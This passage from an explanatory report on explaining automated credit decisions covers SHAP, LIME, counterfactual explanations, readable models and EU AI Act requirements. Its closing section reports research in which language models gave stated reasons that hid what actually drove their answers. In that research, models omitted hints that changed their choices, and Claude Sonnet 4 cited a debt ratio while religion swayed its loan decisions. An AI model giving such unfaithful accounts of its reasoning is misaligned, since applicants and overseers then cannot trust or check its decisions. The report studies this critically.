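SHAP therefore gives income +12.5 and savings −12.5. Added to the base value of 60, they lead back to the applicant's score of 60.

The result changes if we compare the applicant with an approved applicant who has I = 1, S = 1 and a score of 90. Both have the same income, so in either order income changes nothing and the difference in savings lowers the score from 90 to 60. SHAP now assigns 0 to income and −30 to savings, and 90 + 0 − 30 is again 60.

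Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions meets three conditions. The attributions and the base value must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. The proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent, and that decision includes choosing the comparison group. Both results above satisfy all three conditions, so the proof does not make SHAP objective, although providers sometimes cite it as if it did.

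The choice of comparison group affects how well an explanation accounts for a refused loan. The average score of 60 is below the threshold of 70, so comparing the applicant with the average cannot show why they fell short of approval. A comparison with an approved applicant is relevant to the refusal, but the bank then has to say which approved applicant it picked.

The calculation also involves a choice when inputs are correlated. Suppose that out of 100 past applicants, 40 had adequate income and savings, 40 had neither, 10 had only adequate income and 10 had only adequate savings. The average score is 63. Lundberg and Lee's definition sets income to the applicant's value, then draws savings values only from past applicants who also had adequate income. Many calculations instead assume that the inputs are independent and draw savings values from all past applicants. The definition gives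 income +18.5 and savings −21.5, while assuming independence gives income +11 and savings −14. To reproduce a SHAP result, an auditor therefore needs the model, the comparison data and the method used to handle correlated inputs.

Computing exact values for a complicated model such as a neural network soon becomes impractical, because the number of sets doubles with each input and is more than a billion with 30 inputs. Kernel SHAP, a common version, uses a sample of the sets, so its figures are estimates.

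For a model that only adds up points, the calculation is simple if the bank treats the inputs as independent. Each attribution is the applicant's points for an input minus the average points for that input. On the scorecard for the heating loan, the applicant lost 60 points for late payments, 40 for her short time in the job and 16 for existing debts. If the average applicant loses 10, 25 and 30 points, the average score is 635 and SHAP gives:

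635 − 50 − 15 + 14 = 584

Her debts now count as +14 because they lower her score by less than the average applicant's debts do. In the refusal letter drafted earlier, the same debts lowered her score by 16 points. The two statements are compatible because the letter measures from a perfect 700 and SHAP measures from the average, but a bank that sent her both without explaining the difference would have trouble defending either.

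### LIME

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple one, usually a linear formula. It can work with any model, because it only needs to feed in data and collect the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that comes down to this:

1. Make many altered versions of the applicant's data.
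2. Run each one through the model and record the score.
3. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple formula with a limited number of inputs to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

Where x is the applicant, z an altered version, f the model and g the simple formula, the method looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

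The squared term measures how far the simple formula's output is from the model's score. The weight π(z) shrinks as the distance D from the applicant grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and can be a strict limit on the number of inputs in the explanation.

With equal weights, which is what a very large σ amounts to, the arithmetic for the small model is short. Applicants with adequate income score 75 on average and the others 45, a difference of 30. Applicants with adequate savings score 70 on average and the others 50, a difference of 20. The best-fitting linear formula is

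g(I, S) = 35 + 30I + 20S

The additive formula is 5 points off for every combination of inputs, and gives 65 for the applicant who scored 60. The error comes from the interaction between the inputs, because a formula that only adds a separate amount for each input cannot represent a bonus that depends on both.

Equal weights leave out the "local" part of the method. Suppose each changed input cuts a combination's weight to a tenth, so one change leaves a weight of 0.1 and two leave 0.01. The slopes are then about 22 for income and 28 for savings, which makes savings the more important input. (The two slopes are equal, at 25, when each change cuts the weight to a third.) Whoever sets σ can therefore decide which input is listed first. If the bank also limited each explanation to one input, the equally weighted version would mention income and omit the applicant's lack of savings.

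Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb. They show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses one specific weighting and treats absent inputs as SHAP does. Kernel SHAP works this way, so the two methods differ less in how they calculate than in what they compare.

The early case for LIME was mostly that it could help find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly labelled 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Nobody could have seen this fault from the accuracy figure alone. A software company could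 find the same sort of fault in a credit model, for instance if the format of an uploaded payslip affected the score.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME also has limits. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the simple formula fits and telling the user. In the small model, that would mean adding "accurate to within 5 points" to the two slopes.

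### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision by stating what would have changed it, without describing the inside of the model. In its example, a lender refuses a person with an annual income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. The person can follow this explanation without knowing anything about the algorithm, because it describes how the decision depends on facts about them. The Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this kind of statement might be enough.

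In the simplest version, the method looks for the altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x and would get the loan:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here d is a measure of distance and t is the lender's threshold. In the small model, only two changes to a single input are possible for the applicant. Losing her adequate income would lower her score to 40, while having adequate savings would raise it to 90. The counterfactual explanation is therefore "With adequate savings, you would have scored 90 and we would have approved the loan."

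Wachter and colleagues take the idea of counterfactual explanations from philosophers' work on knowledge. If someone would stop believing a claim once a certain fact were false, that fact explains the belief, even if it is a poor reason, such as trusting a person because they are a Capricorn. Similarly, a counterfactual can correctly describe a model that has learned a foolish rule. It describes what would change the score, but does not show whether savings make people repay their loans.

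They want people to receive counterfactuals for approvals as well as refusals, to help them understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change next time. These three aims can require different counterfactuals. On the heating loan, either a clean payment record or more time in her job would have lifted the applicant's score above the threshold. She cannot undo a late payment, so the counterfactual about her job is more useful as advice. But if the bank has recorded someone else's late payments as hers, only the counterfactual about late payments helps her contest the refusal.

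The distance measure has to rank such changes, and no formula settles whether ten more months in a job is a smaller change than €100 less debt a month. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. They recommend giving several counterfactuals instead of only the closest one, and taking into account what the person can change. They also allow combined changes, such as a new career and the income that goes with it, to keep the suggestion realistic.

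A counterfactual applies only if the factors it holds constant don't change. If the applicant saves for two years but loses her job in the meantime, she will score 50 and the lender will refuse her again. Günther and colleagues point out that applicants also tend to assume that exceeding the suggested change can only help, which is not true of every model.

### Models that people can read

The remaining approach is to use a model simple enough that its calculation is the explanation. Lundberg and Lee, who designed SHAP for complex models, agree that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Scorecards are the usual example in lending. Short lists of rules also qualify, as do small *decision trees*, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions.

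A decision tree for the small model needs only two questions: whether the applicant's income is adequate and, if so, whether their savings are adequate. The application is approved if both answers are yes and refused otherwise. This reproduces all four decisions, although not the exact scores. It also shows that the lender requires both adequate income and adequate savings, a rule that none of the post-hoc results above contains.

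Not every linear formula or tree is readable, however. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight. A loan officer can read a scorecard with 12 lines, but one with 400 lines is hard to follow for much the same reason as the neural network. The inputs must also make sense. A loan officer can't interpret a line that deducts 30 points for "behavioural cluster 7" without knowing what the cluster represents.

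### Why the results differ

The small model has now produced four explanations of the same refusal. All four are correct, because each compares the applicant with something different.

| Method | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, against all four combinations | Income +12.5, savings −12.5 | How did each input move the score away from the average of 60? |
| SHAP, against an approved applicant | Income 0, savings −30 | Which inputs account for the gap between 60 and 90? |
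| Linear fit with equal weights | Income 30, savings 20 | How much does the score rise on average when one input becomes adequate? |
| Counterfactual | Adequate savings would raise the score to 90 | What change would have led to approval? |

People make mistakes when they use a result to answer a question from another row. A loan officer who sees "income 0" might conclude that the model ignores income, although the same applicant would have scored 40 with inadequate income. Someone reading the linear fit might advise the applicant to work on her income first because it has the larger slope, but her income is already adequate. Adequate savings would have added 30 points, not the 12.5 that a reader might infer from "savings −12.5".

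A bank that chooses its explanation method after the fact can pick the explanation that suits it. If the applicant claims that the model penalises her for her income, the bank can produce either +12.5 or 0, and both figures are genuine. The best protection is to fix the method, its settings and the comparison group in advance and apply them to every applicant. For a refusal letter, a counterfactual together with a comparison against approved applicants works best, since the applicant wants to know why she didn't get the loan. The average comparison is more useful to a developer looking for faults in the model.

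### A ranking of methods against the AI Act

A more formal attempt to match methods to legal duties comes from Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They went through 30 surveys that together covered more than 100 methods, and kept those that at least ten of the surveys mentioned. They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on three groups of properties:

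- **Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. It includes naming only inputs that mattered (no false positives), missing none that did (no false negatives), and covering the model's whole reasoning.
- **Robustness** covers stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, and resistance to deliberate manipulation.
- **Complexity** covers how short the explanation is and how much detail it gives.

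The ratings are expert judgements. The researchers had ChatGPT write a first draft from their instructions, then checked it against the literature and changed every score.

A lawyer on the team worked out which properties each article requires. In their reading, Article 86 requires an explanation to limit both kinds of error, be stable and be brief, and partly requires it to resist manipulation. They do not think the explanation has to cover the model's whole reasoning, which fits the article's reference to a decision's "main elements". They read Articles 13 and 14 as requiring reasonable coverage but not brevity, presumably because the loan officer can cope with more detail than the applicant.

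A method's score for an article is the average of its results in the three groups, with a weight of 1 for mandatory properties, 0.75 for preferable ones and 0.5 for partial ones. For SHAP under Article 86, the results are 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, so the score is 0.8. The table shows the ratings for five of the methods. Anchors produces short if-then rules, RuleSHAP combines rules with SHAP values, and DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals.

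| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues list SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP as their top three for Article 86. DiCE, a counterfactual method, also scores 0.67 under their formula, so it shares third place. SHAP also leads for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical documentation under Article 11, with 0.76. In both rankings, RuleSHAP comes second and the partial dependence plot, a graph of how the average score changes as one input varies, comes third. The plot is not eligible for Article 86 because it describes the model as a whole and not one person's case.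 LIME, Anchors and DiCE are not eligible for Article 11 because they explain individual cases and not the whole model.

The researchers warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The ratings only compare the methods in the study with one another, and the result depends on careful implementation and on measures such as human oversight. The ranking held when the researchers shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction, but that test did not cover the ratings from 1 to 5, which are more debatable than the weights.

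Another reason not to choose a method from the ranking alone is that the formula takes averages, so strength in one property can make up for failure in another. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which the study treats as mandatory. A bank whose explanation changes each time it runs the software would struggle to defend that explanation by arguing that it is short. If the study had required a stability rating of at least 3, it would have excluded both Anchors and DiCE.

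SHAP's stability rating of 4 also assumes a fixed model and input. It does not account for the choice of comparison group, which changed +12.5 and −12.5 to 0 and −30 in the small model. The study leaves out readable models used to make the decision, so it cannot help a bank choose between a scorecard and a neural network explained with SHAP.

### How well research connects law and methods

Sovrano and colleagues found that earlier surveys concentrated on algorithms and did not systematically match methods to legal requirements. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) started from the law instead, deriving requirements from fiduciary duties, the GDPR, and product safety and liability law. They concluded that each area of law needs explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully meet the requirements of any area.

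The main shortcomings they identify are in correctness and *confidence estimates*, which indicate how far one can rely on an explanation. SHAP and LIME usually give numbers without a margin of error. A loan officer who reads "savings −12.5" cannot tell whether another sample would have given −9 or −16. This kind of doubt tends to decide legal proceedings, so a provider that reports a margin of error with each attribution would remove an obvious ground for challenge.

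If Fresz and colleagues are right that the fields of law differ, a bank should not expect one explanation to serve every purpose. The applicant needs a few reasons she can check. In a product liability case about the scoring software, the parties would want to know whether the model was defective, which no explanation of a single score can show.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports what legal scholars thought of the methods' results. Their views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the study could not identify one method that complies with the GDPR. The scholars were well informed about explainability but had some gaps in their knowledge of the methods' technical properties. This matters in disputes because a judge will probably know less than these specialists about comparison groups and distance measures.

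Some researchers now try to close the gap by working in mixed teams. Hummel and colleagues studied the hospital tool with two people from the company that develops it and with legal and technical specialists in the AI Act, including a former appeals court judge. A bank could do this on a small scale by having a lawyer, a data scientist and a loan officer review the same sample of explanations before it buys a system.

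### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the search for better post-hoc methods is largely a mistake where the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm, and that developers should instead build models that people can interpret from the start.

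Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. A bank that uses SHAP to explain a neural network therefore has to defend both the network and the explanation, and it can be wrong about either. If the bank uses a scorecard, the points listed in its letter to the applicant are the points that produced the score. The explanation matches the model, so any dispute is about the data, the points themselves or the decision.

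Rudin proposes that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, deployers could use an opaque model only after proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors expect that opaque models would rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions under such a rule.

The AI Act contains no such rule, and a strict version would be hard to apply. A bank cannot prove that no readable model exists, only that it searched and found none. A bank that buys its system would also need the software company to do the search. In a milder, workable version, the software company would build the best scorecard it can from the same data, compare it with the network and keep the results in the technical documentation. If the company later has to argue that an opaque model was "appropriate and proportionate" under Article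 14, this comparison will be more convincing than a general statement that neural networks are more accurate.

Readable models also have drawbacks apart from any loss of accuracy. Competitors can copy them more easily, and applicants can learn which answers earn points. The second problem is less serious if the inputs are facts that the bank verifies, such as debts and late payments, because an applicant who pays off a debt to improve her score also improves her finances.

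### What readability costs in accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a lender gives up by using a readable model. Lundberg and Lee write that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often complex, which creates a tension between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* predicts that opaque models would rarely pass Rudin's test, which implies that a readable model of similar accuracy can nearly always be found. Both claims are general, and neither includes a figure for consumer loans. How much a lender loses depends on the data and on how it uses the score.

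In the small model, for example, the linear approximation 35 + 30I + 20S is easier to read than the original because it has no interaction, but it is 5 points off for every combination. Its scores are 35, 55, 65 and 85. With a threshold of 70, it leads to the same four decisions as the original, so an applicant would notice no difference. With a threshold of 62, it would change one of the four decisions by approving the applicant with adequate income and no savings, whom the original would refuse.

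To measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a scorecard over a network, a bank can test both on past loans that the developer did not use to fit either model. If the network misjudges 900 of 10,000 borrowers and the scorecard misjudges 930, the scorecard makes 30 more errors. The bank can compare the losses from those additional errors with the cost of producing, testing and defending post-hoc explanations. It should also check which borrowers each model misjudges, since a small loss of accuracy overall could fall mainly on one group.

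Test results can make the opaque model look better than it is. The classifier that sorted religious posts got 94% right in testing because the test data contained the same accidental patterns as the training data. Lenders learn how a loan turns out only if they grant it, so neither model's accuracy on past borrowers shows how well it judges people like the heating-loan applicant, whom the bank turned away.

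## Whether an explanation is faithful and stable

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods produce an explanation for almost any model and any applicant, even if the explanation is wrong or would change on a second run. An applicant cannot detect either fault from a refusal letter, so the bank has to test for both.

### Faithful, stable and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output. Testing this requires turning the explanation into claims about the model and running the model to check them. For a counterfactual, that means entering the altered application and checking that its score reaches the threshold. Checking that SHAP's figures add up to the score proves little, because two different sets of figures passed that check in the two-input model. For LIME, the usual measure is how far the simple formula's output is from the model's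 for cases near the applicant.

*Stability* can mean two things. Rerunning a method on the same application should give the same explanation, and similar applicants should get similar explanations. In their proposal for explanation cards, Günther and colleagues express the second requirement for SHAP as

|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ

for every input j and every person x in a region around the applicant x₀. The tolerance εⱼ sets how far the attribution for input j may move.

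An explanation can be stable without being faithful. If a bank told every applicant it refused that their income was too low, its explanation would never vary, but it would be false for the heating-loan applicant, who lost no points for income on the scorecard. Faithfulness can also rule out stability. SHAP values add up to the score, so they cannot all stay the same where the score changes abruptly.

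An explanation is *plausible* if it fits what the reader expects, whether or not it describes the model correctly. Most people would accept low income as a reason for a refusal but find the file format of a payslip absurd, even though a badly trained model might depend on it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows that an explanation's appearance can reveal little about the model. The researchers trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels, from which it could learn nothing about cancer. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

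Even a faithful explanation covers only the model, so it can miss what shaped the model's inputs. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, explained a credit model trained on public loan data. A recorded past default ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs in importance, apparently because the lender's internal grade, another input, already reflected it. A letter based on this ranking would describe the model accurately, but a person with a wrongly recorded default would not learn from it that the default had counted against her.

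### When an explanation is informative

A faithful explanation can also be useless. If the bank wrote that the application scored 584 because the model's output was 584, the statement would be true, but the applicant would learn nothing. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) excludes such statements by requiring, at a minimum, that an explanation let its recipient rule out some ways the model might treat other cases.

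Their definition, in the version revised in November 2026, compares two sets of models. Let F be all the models that the recipient considers possible. F_predict contains those that give the applicant her actual score, and F_explain contains those that also give her the same explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other applicants and list every combination of scores that each set of models could assign to them. The explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough sample,

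P(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

In words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a combination of scores that was possible before.

Suppose a score depends only on monthly debt payments D, and the applicant knows that the formula is a straight line. Countless lines give a score of 584 at €640. If the bank adds that every extra €100 lowers the score by 5 points, only the line 616 − 0.05D fits, and she can work out that payments of €240 would give her 604. But suppose she knows only that the score stays within one point of some straight line and may fluctuate around it. The slope at exactly €640 could then come from a fluctuation a few cents wide, so she can't use it to predict the score at €240.

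The proof for SHAP uses the same idea on decision trees of unlimited depth. When SHAP treats inputs as independent, the applicant's attributions depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for people who share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can put each member of a sample in a region so small that nobody in it shares a value with her. The tree can then give the sample any scores, with scores elsewhere adjusted to keep the average the same, without changing her score or her SHAP values, so her explanation rules out nothing about the sample's scores.

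A tree with at most K levels can produce at most 2ᴷ different scores. A large enough sample uses all of these scores, so such adjustments are no longer possible and the explanation becomes informative.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score at the applicant's position | Differentiable functions in general | The slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
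| SHAP | Trees of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchors (if-then rules) with exceptions | Trees of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual found by a search | Trees of any depth; continuous functions in general | The tree's depth is limited, or the score cannot change quickly and the letter gives the counterfactual's score |

Two kinds of explanation are informative even for complex models: an if-then rule without exceptions, and a counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest to the applicant. With such a counterfactual, anyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as she did. Ordinary software searches for a close counterfactual but cannot guarantee that it has found the closest.

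The negative results assume an honest provider and exact calculations, and they hold for any finite number of explanations. A consumer group that collected 1,000 refusal letters still could not be certain how the model would treat the next applicant. It might find likely patterns, but the theory does not yet cover those.

The bank's explanation for the heating loan, "Without the two late payments, your score would have been 644," may still be true of the neural network, but it describes only one hypothetical application. The network could still give 600 points to the same woman if she had no late payments and had been in her job for fifteen months instead of fourteen.

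The bank can solve this problem by adding a fact about the model that it can vouch for. Suppose the software company guarantees that €10 more in monthly debt payments never lowers the score by more than one point. A score of 644 is 24 points above the threshold, so the applicant knows that her monthly debt payments could rise by up to €240 and she would still get the loan.

The theorems apply to real lending only within limits. They assume that inputs vary continuously, so two people almost never share an exact value, but many applicants have exactly two late payments. The definition of informativeness also distinguishes only between some information and none. A model made of 500 trees with eight levels each amounts to one tree of at most 4,000 levels. Because this depth is bounded, a SHAP explanation of the model could count as informative while excluding almost nothing that matters to an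 applicant. Günther and colleagues accept that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient, and leave it to later research to measure how much information an explanation carries.

The applicant therefore cannot draw reliable conclusions about other cases, including her own next application, from a post-hoc explanation alone. She also needs to know something about how the model behaves. A scorecard provides this information because its table shows how every change would affect the score.

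### Explanation cards

Explanation cards would supply the missing facts for more complex models. Günther and colleagues illustrate the need for them with a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. In doing so she is likely to assume three things, and with a complex model each can be wrong:

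- *More is never worse.* She expects that a balance of $16,000, or a higher income, would also lead to approval. The model might refuse her at $16,000.
- *The advice survives other changes.* The bank calculated it for a 32-year-old earning $50,000, but she will be older and better paid when she applies.
- *Similar people get similar advice.* She expects that people of about her age, income and balance could also get the loan by saving roughly $10,000 more.

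The advice still holds after other changes if the suggested application lies inside a box of values, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, in which the model approves everyone. A similar box around the applicant's present position covers the third assumption. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it has at least one of these boxes, so the first assumption alone is not enough.

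The card describes the boxes in words. The card for the applicant without savings warns against opening a checking account. It also states that her housing and other loans make no difference, but that a new job or more dependants might. A card for the applicant with $4,000 could state that the advice holds from age 32 to 36 and for incomes between $48,000 and $60,000, provided the balance is at least $14,000, so that she could see that her plan fits.

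A second card, for SHAP, is for professionals. In its example, a doctor looks at a plot of SHAP values for patients similar to a 43-year-old. The plot suggests that the predicted risk of heart disease rises with age, but for this patient it falls. The card adds two lines that show how far the prediction moves when age changes. If the gap between the lines is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as a forecast. A loan officer would need the same warning about a plot of income.

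A card can show that an explanation is unstable but cannot fix the instability. If the advice holds only for balances between $13,990 and $14,010, the applicant learns that it is nearly worthless. The loan card describes a single decision tree, whose branches directly define the ranges of values within which an explanation holds. Guaranteeing such ranges is harder for a large neural network. Each explanation method and each group of readers also needs its own card, and the SHAP card is fairly technical.

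Nobody has yet tested the cards on users. Günther and colleagues leave to future work what people assume and whether the cards reduce mistakes. A list of conditions might protect applicants from bad plans, or it might confuse them. The card also describes the current model, so if the bank refits that model before the applicant has saved $10,000, the advice may no longer hold, even if she has followed it carefully.

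### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Correct methods can give different results because they answer different questions, as the two-input model showed. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named this problem and studied how often it occurs in practice. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had run into methods that disagreed about the same prediction. Most did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales, but they objected when methods named different top factors, ranked them differently or gave them opposite directions. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

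Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on German credit data than on data about criminal defendants, possibly because the credit data has more inputs. They disagreed at least as much when explaining a neural network as when explaining logistic regression, a much simpler model. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled disagreements by a rule of thumb, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

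Later studies found similar disagreement. On the German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that only six of LIME's ten most important inputs were also in SHAP's top ten. Pratama and Tseng found eight shared inputs on their loan data, but the two methods agreed so little on the order that the agreement could be due to chance. LIME's top factor, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. A letter that lists several factors without ranking them is therefore easier to defend than one that names "the main reason".

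SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the application fixed and changed only the random sample of people used for comparison. In their opening example, a model refuses a loan to "Alice". One run attributes the refusal mainly to the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while another attributes it mainly to her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

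They compared five runs for each person, using samples of 100 people. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top factor differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs for one type of neural network. A more careful sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On the German credit data used in the Alice example, the usual top factor ranked first in about 96% of runs, so her case is extreme. Explanations could be unstable even when confidence in the prediction was high.

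The attributions moved little, but many were so close together that small movements changed their order. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found the opposite. Patel kept an income-prediction model fixed and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% had a large change in SHAP's figure for age without any change of class. The ranking of inputs hardly changed. A bank that checks only the figures or only the ranking could therefore miss a problem. Patel's experiment does not isolate a fault in SHAP, because the model received different ages.

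Given these results, the stability rating of 4 out of 5 that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP seems too high when SHAP is calculated from small samples. Larger samples make the explanation more stable but take longer to process. Saving the random seed, the number that determines the sample, lets an auditor reproduce the explanation exactly, but it hides the fact that another seed would have given a different one. Hwang and colleagues recommend calculating several explanations and reporting how much they vary.

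Another shortcut is to replace the comparison group with a few typical profiles. Hwang and colleagues found that this made reruns much more consistent, but the leading factors often differed from those calculated with the full comparison data. The bank would get a stable explanation of the decision relative to those profiles rather than the full group.

### The interests of the party that explains

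Disagreement between explanation methods matters less when everyone involved has the same goal. For example, a developer looking for faults can try several methods and learn from each. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. They contrast it with an adversarial one, such as a refused loan, where the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no single true reason for its output, so an examiner has no standard for calling one reasonable explanation right and another wrong. The party that explains the decision chooses the method, its settings, the comparison data and, within limits, the model itself. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A bank could therefore mention an applicant's savings and leave out an input it would rather not discuss.

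Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one person from a boosted-tree model and tried them on a logistic regression that had made the same decision. Fewer than half changed the logistic regression's decision. Explanations can also be designed to mislead.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for a supervisory authority but of little use to the applicant, who usually has only the letter. Even without a single true reason for a decision, some explanations can be disproved, since anyone with access to the model can show that a counterfactual fails. The Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" rules out invented reasons, but it does little to help a court choose between 100 true counterfactuals.

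Even if the bank fixes its method in advance, it could choose one that tends to keep certain inputs out of its letters. It should also record which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be less open to manipulation, though they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

### Reasons written by language models

A bank may use a language model to turn SHAP's figures into a letter explaining a loan decision, or it may give the model the whole application and ask for a recommendation with reasons. In both cases the text will probably sound convincing, so plausibility is an even poorer guide than usual to whether the explanation is faithful.

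Pratama and Tseng tested the letter-writing use. They gave a small language model the four leading factors and whether each raised or lowered the risk, and told it to use them without inventing numbers. In the case they examined, a person with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The text presented the applicant's age, income and business plans as counting against the applicant, although all three lowered the risk according to the figures. It did not mention the size of the loan, by far the largest factor.

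This is one case with a weak model, so it gives no error rate, but it does show that instructions alone do not guarantee a correct letter. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: every factor in the text must be among those supplied, its direction must match the one supplied, and the largest factor must appear. If a text fails, the bank should send a standard letter filled in from the figures. The checks compare the text only with the attributions, so they cannot detect errors in the attributions.

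If the language model makes the recommendation, there may be no figures to compare the explanation with. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines its faithfulness as the match between the written steps and the reasoning the model actually used. That reasoning is hard to observe, so researchers usually change the input and check whether the answer and the stated reasons change together.

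*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion about the right answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

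Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and the rate depended more on model family and training than on size. When the hint was a suggestion from the user, the average was 53.9%. In a separate keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The figure for final answers is more worrying for a bank, because a refusal letter would normally draw on the final answer.

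The exact percentages depend on who or what judges the texts. In related work, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The questions also came from academic tests, and loan files contain nothing like a hint about the right answer.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions much closer to lending in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They asked seven language models to decide on loans, job applications or university admissions. For each attribute that might matter, they produced two versions of an application that differed in that attribute and gave both to the models. A single changed decision could be chance, so they tested whether decisions changed more often in one direction than the other. They then checked how often the models gave the attribute as a reason.

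Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It justified both decisions with the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as a decisive problem in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 invented applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, it cited religion among its reasons in only 12.4% of responses.

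These experiments used models from early 2026 or earlier, so the rates may differ for the models that banks would buy now. Some researchers argue that even an incomplete chain of thought can help people monitor a model. A loan officer might well spot a wrong income figure in it. But the bank could not present the chain of thought as proof of why it refused the loan, because the debt ratio in the religion example was real and sounded like a good reason, yet did not explain the difference.

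### Tests before relying on an explanation

An explanation that fails one of these tests may still help a developer find faults, but neither the bank nor an applicant's expert should rely on it in a dispute.

1. Run the method several times with different random samples. The factors in the letter should stay on the list and keep their direction. If two of them swap places, the letter should not rank them.
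2. Enter the counterfactual into the model. With no late payments and everything else unchanged, the network must return the 644 points that the letter promises.
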